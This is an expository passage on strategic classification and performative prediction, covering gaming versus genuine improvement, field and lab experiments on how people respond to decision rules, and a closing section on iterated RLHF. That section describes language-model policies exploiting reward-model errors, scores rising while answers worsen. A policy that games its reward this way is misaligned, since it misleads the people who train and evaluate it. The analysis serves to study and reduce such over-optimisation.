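Even a designer who knows which features are causes may struggle to choose a rule. In *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*, Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022) study a case where a weighted sum of people's original features shows who is qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and everyone who responds raises the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

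Suppose both kinds of preparation have a weight of 1 per hour in the true rule, subject teaching costs 0.5 an hour and drilling costs 0.25. Applicants drill, and anyone up to four hours short of the cutoff gets in without improving. Raising the cutoff by four hours keeps these applicants out and still admits everyone who was originally qualified, but nobody improves. The university could instead halve the weight on drilling, so that both activities give the same return on effort. If people choose subject teaching in a tie, some of them become qualified. However, the rule then makes less use of the information in drilling hours about the original applicants.

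If subject teaching had offered the better return from the start, the true rule would have been the best possible rule. Everyone who could manage to become qualified would have done so.

Ahmadi and colleagues also consider a university that chooses from a list of admission criteria, where meeting any one is enough. Each applicant takes the easiest route to admission. To admit as many qualified people as possible without admitting anyone unqualified, the university starts with the whole list and deletes any criterion that an applicant would meet by gaming. A deletion can push an applicant towards another criterion that they would also game, so the university checks again until no gaming is left. Every applicant who would become qualified under some list that admits no one unqualified also does so under the final list.

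The university can learn such a list without knowing applicants' options in advance by watching which criterion each applicant meets and whether they turn out to be qualified. With 20 criteria, about 2,400 applicants are enough to keep false acceptances below 5% of the population with 95% confidence.

The problem becomes much harder if the university is willing to accept up to k unqualified people. It then has to decide which gameable criteria to keep, and Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding the best choice is NP-hard.

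Improvement also changes the share of each group that is qualified, which matters for fairness. If these shares differ between two groups, a rule generally can't have equal error rates for both and also make acceptance equally informative about both. Penn and Patty (2026) show in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* that an institution can achieve both by adjusting rewards or penalties until the groups behave alike. The same decision may then have different consequences for members of different groups.

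### Accuracy before and after people respond

Genuine improvement can make prediction easier. In the earlier cutoff example, scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and nobody raised theirs by more than 0.2. Suppose now that the score equals the chance of repaying. If nobody responds, the best cutoff is 0.5, with an error rate of 25%. If people respond and raising their scores really makes them more likely to repay, the error rate is 27% at a cutoff of 0.5 but only 23% at 0.7. The people who move end up at the cutoff, and borrowers with a 70% chance of repaying are easier to predict than borrowers with a 50% chance. A cutoff of 0.7 was also best when all the changes were gaming. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, likewise find that a rule designed for pure gaming is a better substitute for the best rule than a rule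 that ignores responses.

A demanding rule can even eliminate errors. In an example based on a theorem in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), a student succeeds if her hours of subject teaching, measured relative to a norm, plus a hidden factor between −1 and 1 add up to at least zero. The university can't tell which students with between −1 and 1 hours will succeed. If it requires 1 hour above the norm and students are willing to add at least 2 hours, everyone in the uncertain range moves up to 1 and succeeds. Those who still can't reach 1 would have failed anyway. However, some students have to take extra teaching even though they would have succeeded without it.

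These results require that someone who moves to a new feature value has the same prospects as people who already had that value. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) shows that this holds for any rule that uses only causal features, if the hidden causes are independent of those features. Independence fails if, for example, motivated students take more hours of subject teaching. In past records, some of the effect of motivation then looks like an effect of teaching, so even a rule based only on subject teaching overestimates how well students will do if they add hours in response to it.

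Using only causal features makes predictions less accurate when other features carry information about hidden causes. Suppose grades equal hours of subject teaching plus motivation, which the university can't see. Teaching hours and motivation are independent, each with a variance of 1. Drilling hours equal motivation plus random noise, also with a variance of 1. A rule based on subject teaching alone has an average squared error of 1. Adding drilling hours with a weight of 0.5 reduces the error to 0.5, because drilling is a sign of motivation.

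Now suppose half of the applicants, regardless of motivation, respond by adding 4 hours of drilling. The rule overestimates their grades by 2 points more than before. Shavit and colleagues prove that when responses are unrelated to the original features, the total error is the error on the original population plus the error in predicting the effect of the response. Here the total is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. The error of the rule based on subject teaching stays at 1, because any hours people add raise their grades as predicted.

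If people go on drilling as before, refitting the other rule reduces its weight on drilling to ⅙ and its error to 0.83. So the correlate is still useful to a university that can refit its rule as people respond. But people would probably drill less at the lower weight, which would make drilling informative again, and the next refit would then raise the weight on drilling.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested a method that keeps features that correlate with the outcome but don't cause it, and models both how people respond and how outcomes change. On credit-card fraud records with simulated responses, it was 86.6% accurate, compared with 78.4% for a method that treated every change as gaming and 66.7% for ordinary training. The researchers had to specify which features were causal, and they used a fitted function to generate the outcomes after people responded. A model retrained on causal features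 alone also became more accurate over ten rounds, but its gains were much smaller.

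## How people respond in experiments and in the field

Most of the models so far assume that people know the rule and choose their exact best response to it. The convergence theorems of Perdomo and colleagues don't require this, but they do assume that a small change in the model changes the population's data only a little. Evidence from credit scores, exams, phone use and job applications bears on both assumptions.

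### The missing crowd at the cutoff

A histogram of scores can show whether people respond exactly. If they do, the cutoff of 0.7 in the earlier example leaves a spike of applicants at exactly 0.7 and nobody just below it. The spike remains even when costs differ between people, because costs determine whether a person moves but not where to. If people only approximately maximize their benefit, the spike spreads out, but the gap remains because nobody stops short of the cutoff. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* proves that exact responders cannot produce a smooth distribution of scores unless the rule has no effect on them.

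Real scores are often distributed smoothly, even around important cutoffs. US credit scores run from 300 to 850, and lenders commonly used 620 as the cutoff for prime loans, yet the distribution of scores from 2003 shows no jump at 620. Yelp rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star, which affects how many customers they get. Some restaurants leave fake reviews, but restaurant ratings don't bunch at the rounding points either.

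New York's high school exit exams did show a jump at the pass mark before 2012, but teachers caused it by adjusting scores to just above the cutoff while grading. The jump disappeared after the state reformed its grading procedures, although students had as much reason to pass as before. The teachers knew the cutoff and could set a score precisely, whereas students can study harder but can't choose their exact score.

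The credit evidence is weaker than the exam evidence because lenders use different cutoffs and look at more than the score. Researchers also can't tell from a smooth histogram whether people respond imprecisely or don't respond at all. To find out, they have to set the rule and observe how people respond.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, ran a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They built an app that resembled Kenya's "digital credit" apps, which decide on loans from how applicants use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time. The app ran in the background for up to 16 weeks and recorded activity such as calls and texts, but not their content. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app instead paid people to use their phones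 as, for example, a high earner would.

The researchers first measured how hard each behaviour was to change. They recorded normal phone use in weeks with no incentive, and in other weeks they paid people for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. Their model assumes that changing a behaviour by m units costs αm²/2. A person who receives b per unit then gains bm − αm²/2, which is highest at m = b/α, so the researchers could estimate α from the size of the response.

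The number of texts was very easy to change. Each cent of reward per text added about 25 texts a week, while each cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. Outgoing communication was easier to change than incoming, and simple averages were easier to change than measures of variability. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found changes 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th. This variation between people damages predictions, whereas a uniform shift, like the one in the earlier credit simulation, does little harm.

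Ordinary regression chooses the weights β that best fit people's normal behaviour x. Björkegren and colleagues instead minimize the average of

[y − β₀ − β·(x + C⁻¹β)]²,

where y is the correct payment, β₀ is a constant, C contains the costs and C⁻¹β is the predicted change in behaviour. The weights appear twice, once in the prediction and once in the response, just as θ does in the performative risk. The method therefore estimates the performatively optimal linear rule, with a response measured from people instead of an assumed one.

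The standard rule for income paid 0.625 cents per outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents per outgoing text. Dividing these amounts by the estimated costs, 0.591 and 0.035, gives a predicted response of about one extra call and 11 fewer texts a week. The new rule kept most of the reward for calls but cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents. It also replaced incoming texts, which the standard rule rewarded slightly, with evening texts.

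In the final stage, the researchers randomly varied which rule people faced and whether the app disclosed it. Disclosure included a calculator that showed what each change in behaviour would earn. The table gives the typical error in the payments (the root mean squared error) across three targets: income, intelligence and overall phone activity.

| Rule | Kept secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $4.00 | $4.93 |
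| Anticipates manipulation | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues emphasize that the new rule's error when disclosed was only 8% above that of the secret standard rule. But the new rule did 13% worse when disclosed than when secret. Both rules predicted poorly even when secret. Phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income, and the typical error was larger than the average payment of about $3.

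People in the experiment who had to guess what a high earner's phone use looks like made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. Those who saw the rule changed their behavior in the predicted direction, making about 12 more calls and sending 16 fewer texts. But the standard errors were 9 and 15, so neither average change is clearly different from zero.

Measuring costs in this way is expensive, so a lender might prefer to retrain. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, retraining took more than a thousand published rules to approach equilibrium when it used all past data, and it alternated between two rules when it used only the latest round. A rule based on costs that were wrong by a factor of two still did far better than ordinary regression. Asking experts for rough estimates may be cheaper than measuring costs. The researchers surveyed 177 people,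 including academics and online workers. Their estimates were too low overall but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs.

### Mistakes with a rule in plain view

People who can see a rule may still not know how to respond to it. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 people online to advise a family member applying to college. An AI system would predict admission from a weighted sum of scores, and a bar chart showed the true weights. Participants had 10 hours to divide between the features. Each feature gained 5 points an hour for the first four hours spent on it, 2.5 for the next four, and 1 after that.

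Each participant saw either two features (a resume and a cover letter) or four (those plus an interview and a LinkedIn profile), with weights that were either similar or clearly unequal.

| Version | Best answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, similar weights | 21 | 6 |
| Four features, similar weights | 14 | 11 |
| Two features, unequal weights | 5 | 19 |
| Four features, unequal weights | 1 | 23 |

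When the weights were unequal, people spent too little time on the most important feature, falling short by an average of 2.1 hours with two features and 4.1 hours with four. In the four-feature version, 18 of 24 people spent time on the LinkedIn profile, although the best allocation gave it none. Some mistakes were unrelated to the weights. When the weights were similar, people who answered badly tended to spend too long on the resume, which started with the lowest score.

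Ebrahimi and colleagues explain the main pattern with a formula from psychology, in which people perceive a weight w as exp(−(−ln w)^γ). A γ of 1 means accurate perception, and lower values mean more distortion. They estimate that γ was at most 0.64 in the two-feature version. If the resume has a weight of 0.75, the best plan is to spend 8 hours on the resume and 2 on the letter. With γ = 0.64, a person perceives the resume's weight as 0.64 and the letter's as 0.36. After 4 hours on the resume, the letter seems the better use of time, and the person ends up spending 6 hours on the resume and 4 on the letter.

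This mistake matters less than the table might suggest. With the weights in this example, the best plan adds 25 points to the total and the mistaken one adds 23.75, only 5% less. Counting perfect answers is a fair test of whether people best-respond exactly, but it exaggerates how badly they respond. The task was also hypothetical, and people with a real college place at stake might think harder.

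### Why mistakes can hurt the institution

Applicants who are bad at gaming a bank's rule help the bank if those who must change their features to be accepted are unqualified, and hurt it if they are qualified. In the earlier cutoff example, the applicants who change their features are unqualified when the cutoff is 0.5 and qualified when it is 0.7. If half of them fall short by mistake, the bank's error drops from 20% to 10% at the 0.5 cutoff but rises from zero to 10% at 0.7, which is the better cutoff when everyone games perfectly.

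Ebrahimi and colleagues find the same two possibilities in simulations with several features. Misperception hurts the institution when it loses more from the qualified people who fall short than it saves on the unqualified people who do. Even an institution that knows about the bias and adjusts its rule as well as it can may do worse than it would with perfectly rational applicants. In one of their examples, this adjustment leaves qualified applicants better off than they would be without the bias.

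*Beyond Rational Illusion*, by Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), replaces the cost-benefit calculation with prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. A person picks the change that maximizes

w(p)(1 − r)^α − κ·w(1 − p)·r^β − κλc^β.

Here p is the person's believed chance of acceptance after the change, and c is the cost of the change. The function w overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. The reference point r is the person's rough idea of how close they already are to acceptance, so someone who expects a loan has little to gain and a lot to lose. The constant κ, 2.25 by default, makes losses count for more than gains, and λ sets the weight of the cost. The exponents α and β make people less sensitive to each further gain or loss.

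A rule built for rational people can be too strict or too lenient when people are biased. If the only bias is that effort feels 2.25 times as great as it is, applicants in the cutoff example raise their scores by at most 0.089 instead of 0.2. A cutoff of 0.7 then wrongly rejects everyone between 0.5 and 0.611, or 11% of the population, which Lv and colleagues call over-defence. If fear of rejection instead drives people to raise their scores by up to 0.3, the same cutoff wrongly accepts those between 0.4 and 0.5, which is under-defence. Loss aversion can contribute to both errors because it makes both effort and rejection feel worse. A bank therefore can't use the theory to decide which way to adjust its cutoff until someone has estimated the constants.

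Lv and colleagues tested their method on six datasets with simulated biased responses. It was 9 to 13 percentage points more accurate than a classifier designed for rational people. When the simulated people were rational, the two methods performed about equally well on most datasets. Leaving out any one of the three biases reduced accuracy by only 1 to 1.5 points. These tests show that modelling the biases helps when simulated people have them, but not whether real applicants have them in these proportions.

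### Responding to the assessor

People also change their behaviour when all they know about the rule is who or what applies it. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants in total. People who believed that an AI would assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor.

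One study measured the same people twice, at least four days apart. In the first round, participants rated on a seven-point scale how analytically they approach tasks. The average was 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI. Among people who faced both kinds of assessor, the averages were 5.52 for the human and 6.00 for the AI. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would get the job under AI assessment but not human assessment. The researchers chose that cutoff as an illustration, but other cutoffs gave similar patterns.

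The effect was smaller when the answers had consequences. In another study, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes, four of them analytical, to qualify for a research pool. The ranks of the four analytical attributes could total between 10 and 26, and a lower total meant a more analytical self-description. The median total was 16 for people assessed by an algorithm and 18 for those assessed by a person. A field trial with 278 freelancers applying for a real job found a difference of 0.4 on a seven-point scale, but the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment.

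Goergen and colleagues trace the effect to a belief that AI values analytical traits. When the researchers asked participants to consider why an algorithm might do the opposite of what they expected, the effect disappeared. When asked why an AI might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, participants described themselves as slightly less analytical than they did for a human assessor. Telling applicants that an AI would make the early assessments and a human the final decision produced results in between.

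This is a problem for the distribution map, which makes the data depend only on the model's parameters. Suppose a firm replaces its recruiter with a model that makes exactly the same decisions. The decision rule hasn't changed, but applicants will describe themselves differently once they hear about the switch. To predict what they will say, the firm needs to know what they believe about the model as well as what the model does.

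### Sharp responses and strong ones

Individual applicants seem to respond less sharply than exact best response implies. Institutions, however, may respond too sharply for the convergence theorems to apply. Farina and Perdomo give the example of public schools that offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. They report that in Wisconsin the likelihood of graduating changes abruptly at the cutoff and is higher just below it than just above. A tiny change in a prediction could therefore make a large difference to a student's outcome.

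*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a system in Wisconsin where the cause of such a jump is hard to establish. From 2012 to 2023, the state gave schools a dropout risk score for each student in grades 6 to 9, based on more than 40 features. It didn't tell schools how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. The example therefore shows how a sharp response could arise but is weak evidence that schools intervened at the cutoff. Even a sharp response for individuals changes the population's data gradually if few students have scores near the cutoff, as with the doctors in the earlier cutoff example.

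A model can also strongly influence people who aren't trying to influence it. Hardt and colleagues use an earlier study of search advertising to put a lower limit on performative power, the average change that a firm can cause in people's behaviour. Moving an advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view to a baseline of about 0.0233, an increase of 21%. This estimate comes from observational data, whereas the browser-extension study by Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured the power of online search directly.

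A 21% increase from one change of position is substantial, but it doesn't determine whether retraining would converge, because the influence ratio ρ also depends on how much a retrained model would reorder the adverts. If the order stayed almost the same, even a large effect of position would add little feedback between rounds.

### Adding noise to the response

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* proposes a simple fix for the assumption that people best respond exactly. People still weigh benefits against costs, but each person gets the rule slightly wrong, best responding to θ + η instead of θ. The personal error η is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It could reflect confusion, a partly hidden rule or limited control over one's own features. Because the noise changes the target people choose, not how accurately they reach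 it, nobody makes a change whose cost exceeds the value of acceptance.

In the cutoff example, suppose each applicant's estimate of the cutoff is off by an amount spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. Half the applicants aim too low. Someone just below the true cutoff therefore has a 50% chance of getting in, and this chance falls to zero for people who start 0.2 below it.

| Cutoff | Error with exact responses | Error with noisy responses | Social burden |
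|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 7.5% | 0 |
| 0.55 | 15% | 7.5% | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 10% | 7.5% | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 12.5% | 0.20 |

The cutoff that was perfect against exact responses is now the worst in the table, and it also places the largest burden on qualified people. The paper proves a general version of this result for rules with a single score. It considers all models of behaviour in which people never spend more than acceptance is worth and a lower cutoff never makes anyone's result worse. Under mild conditions, exact best response leads to the highest optimal cutoff of these models, and so to the highest social burden. In the paper's simulations, the optimal cutoff and the social burden both fall as the noise increases.

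Noise can also keep retraining from oscillating. When responses were exact, a few applicants who ignored the rule were enough to make retraining oscillate. Noise spreads out the applicants who had bunched at the cutoff, and the share of qualified people rises gradually with the score. Retraining from a cutoff of 0.5 then gives 0.533, 0.544, 0.548 and so on, approaching 0.55, the only stable cutoff. If 10% of applicants ignore the rule, retraining still converges, to about 0.54.

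More generally, the paper proves that a locally stable rule exists whenever the population's response is smooth enough, even when some people ignore the rule. Noise makes the response smooth. When the rule changes by a distance d, the probability of any event in the resulting data changes by at most d/(2σ). With σ = 0.1, moving a cutoff by 0.01 changes these probabilities by at most 5 percentage points. If the loss is smooth and strongly convex, enough noise can therefore make the original convergence theorem apply to a population.

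A bank could estimate σ by asking a sample of people what they think the rule is, without deploying anything new. The guarantee for this approach is weak, however. If σ̂ is the estimate and m the number of features, the excess risk is at most

√(m·|σ² − σ̂²| / min(σ², σ̂²)).

With one feature, a true σ of 0.10 and an estimate of 0.11, this bound allows an excess risk of 0.46, which is too large to be useful in practice when the loss is an error rate. The actual excess may be far smaller.

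Random errors that average out to zero also don't describe the people in the experiments very well. Ebrahimi and colleagues' participants mostly underrated the most important feature, and Goergen and colleagues' participants shared a belief about what AI values. Shared errors like these change which rule is best. If applicants in the cutoff example all guess too low, by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, a cutoff of 0.5 makes no errors and a cutoff of 0.7 wrongly rejects 20% of the population. If they guess too high by the same amounts, the best cutoff is 0.6, with an error of 5%. A bank that surveys its applicants therefore needs to measure the average error in their beliefs as well as the spread.

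## Reward models trained on outputs of the policy they shaped

In iterated RLHF, a policy takes the place of the bank's applicants. Its answers are a best response, with the reward model's score as the benefit and the penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the original language model, as the cost. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the process as a version of strategic classification. People in the college-admission experiment often misjudged a rule they could see, but a policy in training gets a score for each of many thousands of its answers. It can therefore exploit a reward model far more thoroughly than a student can exploit an admissions rule.

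Let θ be the parameters of the reward model, r_θ(y) its score for answer y, and λ the weight of the penalty. For a given prompt, the ideal policy produces answer y with probability

π_θ(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r_θ(y)/λ) / Z,

where π_ref is the reference policy and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Raters then compare pairs of answers drawn from π_θ. Each case z consists of a prompt, two answers and the rater's choice, and D(θ) is the distribution of these cases. The loss is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gave to the rater's actual choice. Fitting the next reward model to the new comparisons is one round of repeated retraining.

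Suppose for now that people's judgments never change, so a given pair of answers always gets the same split of votes. Deployment then affects only which pairs people see. Several consequences follow from the definitions alone.

### When the reward model can represent people's judgments

If raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula with some true scores r*, then r* is stable whichever outputs the policy shows them. The log loss on a pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true share of votes. The true scores achieve this for every pair, so no other model has a lower loss on any collection of pairs.

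If every answer has some chance of appearing and comparisons are unlimited, retraining recovers the true scores (up to a constant) in a single round. This holds however sensitive the distribution map is, even if a tiny change in the scores would change the policy drastically. An influence ratio below 1 is sufficient for convergence but isn't necessary here.

A wrong reward model can persist because the number of comparisons is limited. Suppose answers A, B and C have true scores of 0, 1 and 2, the reference policy produces them equally often, and λ is 0.5. The first reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of −5. The policy then produces C about once in 185,000 answers. The next thousand comparisons will almost certainly contain only A and B, and the current model already fits those perfectly. They therefore provide no evidence that C is the best answer, just as a lender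 gets no repayment data on the applicants it rejected, some of whom might have repaid.

### When it cannot

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the best-fitting reward model generally depends on the policy that produced the answers. An answer's score summarizes how it compares with the other answers in the data, and a different policy produces different answers for comparison. If no set of scores the model can assign matches people's judgments, retraining can converge to different outcomes.

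Suppose answers are short, medium or long, and a reward model scores them by length alone, as −w, 0 and w. Raters like short and long answers equally and prefer either to a medium one 73% of the time, which corresponds to true scores of 1, 0 and 1. No value of w fits these judgments. The reference policy produces all three lengths equally often, and λ is 0.2.

By chance, the first batch of comparisons gives the reward model a slight lean towards length, with w = 0.1. The policy now produces long answers 51% of the time and short ones 19%. Raters usually prefer both long and short answers to medium ones, but they now see more long-medium pairs than short-medium pairs, so refitting raises w to 0.15. Further rounds give 0.24, 0.38, 0.59, 0.82 and 0.94, approaching 0.97, where 99% of answers are long. If the first batch had leaned the other way, with w = −0.1, the same raters and method would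 have led to a policy that gives short answers 99% of the time.

A heavier penalty removes the split. With λ at 0.5, a lean of 0.1 shrinks to 0.06 in one round and then fades to zero. The only stable model has w = 0 and ignores length, so a third of the answers are of the medium length that people like least. By the raters' standards, this is worse than either lopsided outcome, with an average true score of 0.67 compared with 0.99.

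Another remedy is a model that can represent more kinds of judgment. Munos and colleagues propose a preference model, which takes both answers as input and directly predicts which one a person will choose. With enough capacity and data, its predictions don't depend on which policy produced the answers. However, it still learns nothing about pairs that nobody sees.

A preference model can also represent cycles, which may arise even if every rater is consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, one group of raters prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and another prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent between all other pairs. If the groups are equally large, the population prefers 2 to 1, 1 to 3 and 3 to 2, each by two to one. A reward model still has to rank the answers. Answer 1 gets the highest score if the group that prefers 2 to 1 is slightly smaller than the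 others, and answer 2 does if that group is slightly larger. A policy that only maximizes reward switches completely from one to the other. Munos and colleagues instead look for a policy that no other policy beats in direct comparison, which here is close to an equal mix of the three answers.

### Why low loss is the wrong goal

A reward model can have a low performative risk because its policy produces comparisons that are easy to predict. Suppose raters compare two types of answer pairs. In type A, the answers differ mainly in tone, and 90% of raters prefer the friendlier one. In type B, the answers differ in substance, and raters split 60 to 40. The true reward model leads to a policy that produces equal numbers of each type. Another reward model exaggerates the appeal of a friendly tone, predicting that 95% of raters will prefer the friendlier answer in type A, and its policy varies the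 tone so much that 90% of pairs are type A.

| Reward model | Prediction on A | Prediction on B | Share of A it induces | Log loss on its own data | Log loss on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.90 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| Exaggerated | 0.95 | 0.60 | 90% | 0.378 | 0.509 |

The exaggerated model has the lower performative risk, although it is wrong about people and no better than the true model on any pair. Switching to it raises the loss on the existing comparisons by 0.010, and steering then lowers the loss by 0.131. A developer searching for the performatively optimal reward model would therefore choose it over the true model. Retraining would replace it, because the best fit to its own data predicts 90% on type A.

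A high loss can be just as misleading. If a policy improves until its two answers are always equally good, raters choose between them at random, and even a perfect reward model has a log loss of 0.693.

One way to avoid rewarding steering is to test every model on data that no model has influenced. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli, 2025) does this for linear regression with a quadratic penalty. In the simplest version of the paper's setting, retraining converges to θ*/(1 + δ − b), the same kind of limit as in Hardt's video example. Here θ* is the true coefficient, b the feedback and δ the penalty, so a penalty equal to the feedback recovers θ* exactly. But a single penalty can't correct features with different amounts of feedback. If b is 0 for one feature and 0.6 for another, a penalty of 0.3 shrinks the first coefficient to 0.77 times its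 true value and inflates the second to 1.43 times.

This formula applies when a model changes outcomes, not when a policy changes which answers people compare. The test can still be applied to reward models, and on the even mix in the table it ranks the true model first. But a fixed set of comparisons contains none of the new kinds of answer that later policies learn to give, and a reward model is most likely to misjudge those answers.

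### Four rounds with simulated raters

According to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a reward model trained on the initial model's outputs has seen mostly low-scoring answers, so its high scores become unreliable as the policy improves. Developers began collecting new comparisons for this reason. In over-optimization, the policy exploits errors in the reward model, and its scores keep rising while its answers get worse. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) attributes this to policies that drift away from the reward model's training data. A theoretical analysis, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), finds that comparisons closer to the policy's own outputs can reduce this mismatch.

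Wolf and colleagues tested how well iteration works, using instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating RLHF. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters. The reward models they trained had 70 million parameters (160 million in some runs), and the policy had 410 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the simulated rater picked the better answer to each, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. They ran most versions with eight random seeds and measured quality by the large model's scores on 2,000 unseen instructions.

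They varied three parts of the process:

| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | The latest round only; all rounds pooled; a sample from all rounds, equal in size to one round |
| Reward given to the policy | The latest reward model; the mean or the minimum of all the models' scores; one model with averaged parameters |
| Starting point for the policy | The original model; the last policy; a point in between |

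Iteration helped in most versions. In the first round, quality collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the original model. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy's answers are under the new policy than under the original model. For a 256-token answer, the longest allowed, 200 nats means that a typical token is about twice as likely as before. By the fourth round, policies that started from the original model kept positive scores at such distances. The small reward models also agreed increasingly well with the large one.

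Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Most of the benefit seems to come from having more data rather than from including data from earlier policies. By the fourth round, the pooled version had about 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000. Sampling 1,000 comparisons from all rounds was only slightly better than using the latest round. The result therefore seems to give only limited support to fitting to all past data, the method that stopped the flipping example from oscillating. Fresh data also helped by itself, since a fourth-round reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons did much better than the first-round model, which had the same number.

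Combining several of the smallest reward models was no better than using the latest one. By the fourth round, using the mean or minimum score from the larger models gave results close to those of pooling.

Results depended heavily on which model the policy started from in each round. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice, although it limits how far the policy can improve. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered, and their average quality did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a point between the two gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover.

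For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained in every version. Even in the fourth round, the small and large models' score distributions diverged again when the policy moved far enough from the original.

These experiments isolate the effect of what raters see, because the simulated rater's preferences never change. The rater also gives each answer a single score, so its preferences contain no cycles. Wolf and colleagues measured quality and over-optimization rather than convergence, and four rounds are too few to tell whether the reward models were converging to a stable one.

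### Can the penalty make retraining converge?

Wolf and colleagues argue that the convergence theorem for repeated retraining does not cover iterated RLHF. The theorem requires the map from reward models to comparisons to have finite sensitivity, which it generally lacks because a small change in a reward model can lead to a very different optimal policy.

The argument is right for a policy that simply maximizes reward. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that such a policy can jump whenever two actions tie for best, because the slightest change in reward breaks the tie. Xu also proves that adding a bonus for randomness removes the jumps. The same calculation applies to a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. If no score changes by more than Δ, the probability of any set of answers changes by at most

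Δ/(2λ).

The sensitivity is therefore finite for any positive λ, provided the scores change smoothly with the reward model's parameters. In principle, the penalty restores the condition that Wolf and colleagues found missing.

In practice, the penalty may be far too weak. With λ = 1, changing every score by up to 0.01 moves the policy by at most half a percentage point. Wolf and colleagues used λ = 0.0001, for which the bound allows the policy to change completely when scores change by 0.0002. Their penalty for moving 200 nats from the original model was only 0.02 points of reward, and a lead of that size means that raters prefer the higher-scoring answer 50.5% of the time. In the example with answer lengths, each round multiplies a small lean by about 0.31/λ, which is 0.62 at λ = 0.5 but about 3,100 at λ = 0.0001.

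The formula describes an ideal policy, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained theirs for 6,000 steps with proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm. Stopping early may weaken the policy's response to the reward model, but the theorem does not account for this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the same ideal policy to show that a shift of Δr in the difference between two answers' scores multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by exp(Δr/λ), and notes that nobody has yet measured the size of this effect in real RLHF systems.

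Besides finite sensitivity, the theorem requires a strongly convex loss. The Bradley–Terry log loss is nearly flat when the model is confident about a pair, and completely flat when the two answers are identical, because their scores cancel. A policy that concentrates on a few answers therefore reduces the curvature of the reward model's loss. A quadratic penalty on the reward model's parameters would add curvature, but it does not in general make a neural network's loss convex.

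The choice of reference policy matters as much as the penalty weight λ. If the reference is always the original model, the ideal policy depends only on the latest reward model. If each round penalizes distance from the previous round's policy, the effects of successive reward models accumulate. If the scores don't change, four rounds at λ = 1 produce the same policy as a single round at λ = 0.25. Under this scheme, the comparisons depend on the whole history of reward models, so iterated RLHF behaves like a population with memory and no longer has a simple distribution map.

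Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, worked out the consequences for a related method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The policy maximizes its chance of winning against sampled answers, minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference. For the three groups of raters with cyclic preferences, and a fixed reference that produces the three answers equally often, their results give these ranges when all comparisons come from the latest policy:

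| Penalty weight λ | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| Above 0.144 | Converges from any starting policy |
| 0.096 to 0.144 | No guarantee of convergence |
| Below 0.096 | Oscillates around the equal mix |

Taking half of the answers from a fixed source halves both thresholds. If the reference follows the policy completely, the policy oscillates regardless of the weight.

When people's preferences are consistent, a reference that follows the policy completely makes the policy collapse onto the single most popular answer. If the reference follows only partway, the policy doesn't collapse completely, but it can still come close. For example, if the reference is a geometric average that gives the latest policy a weight of 0.9, the policy ends up where it would with a fixed reference and a tenth of the penalty.

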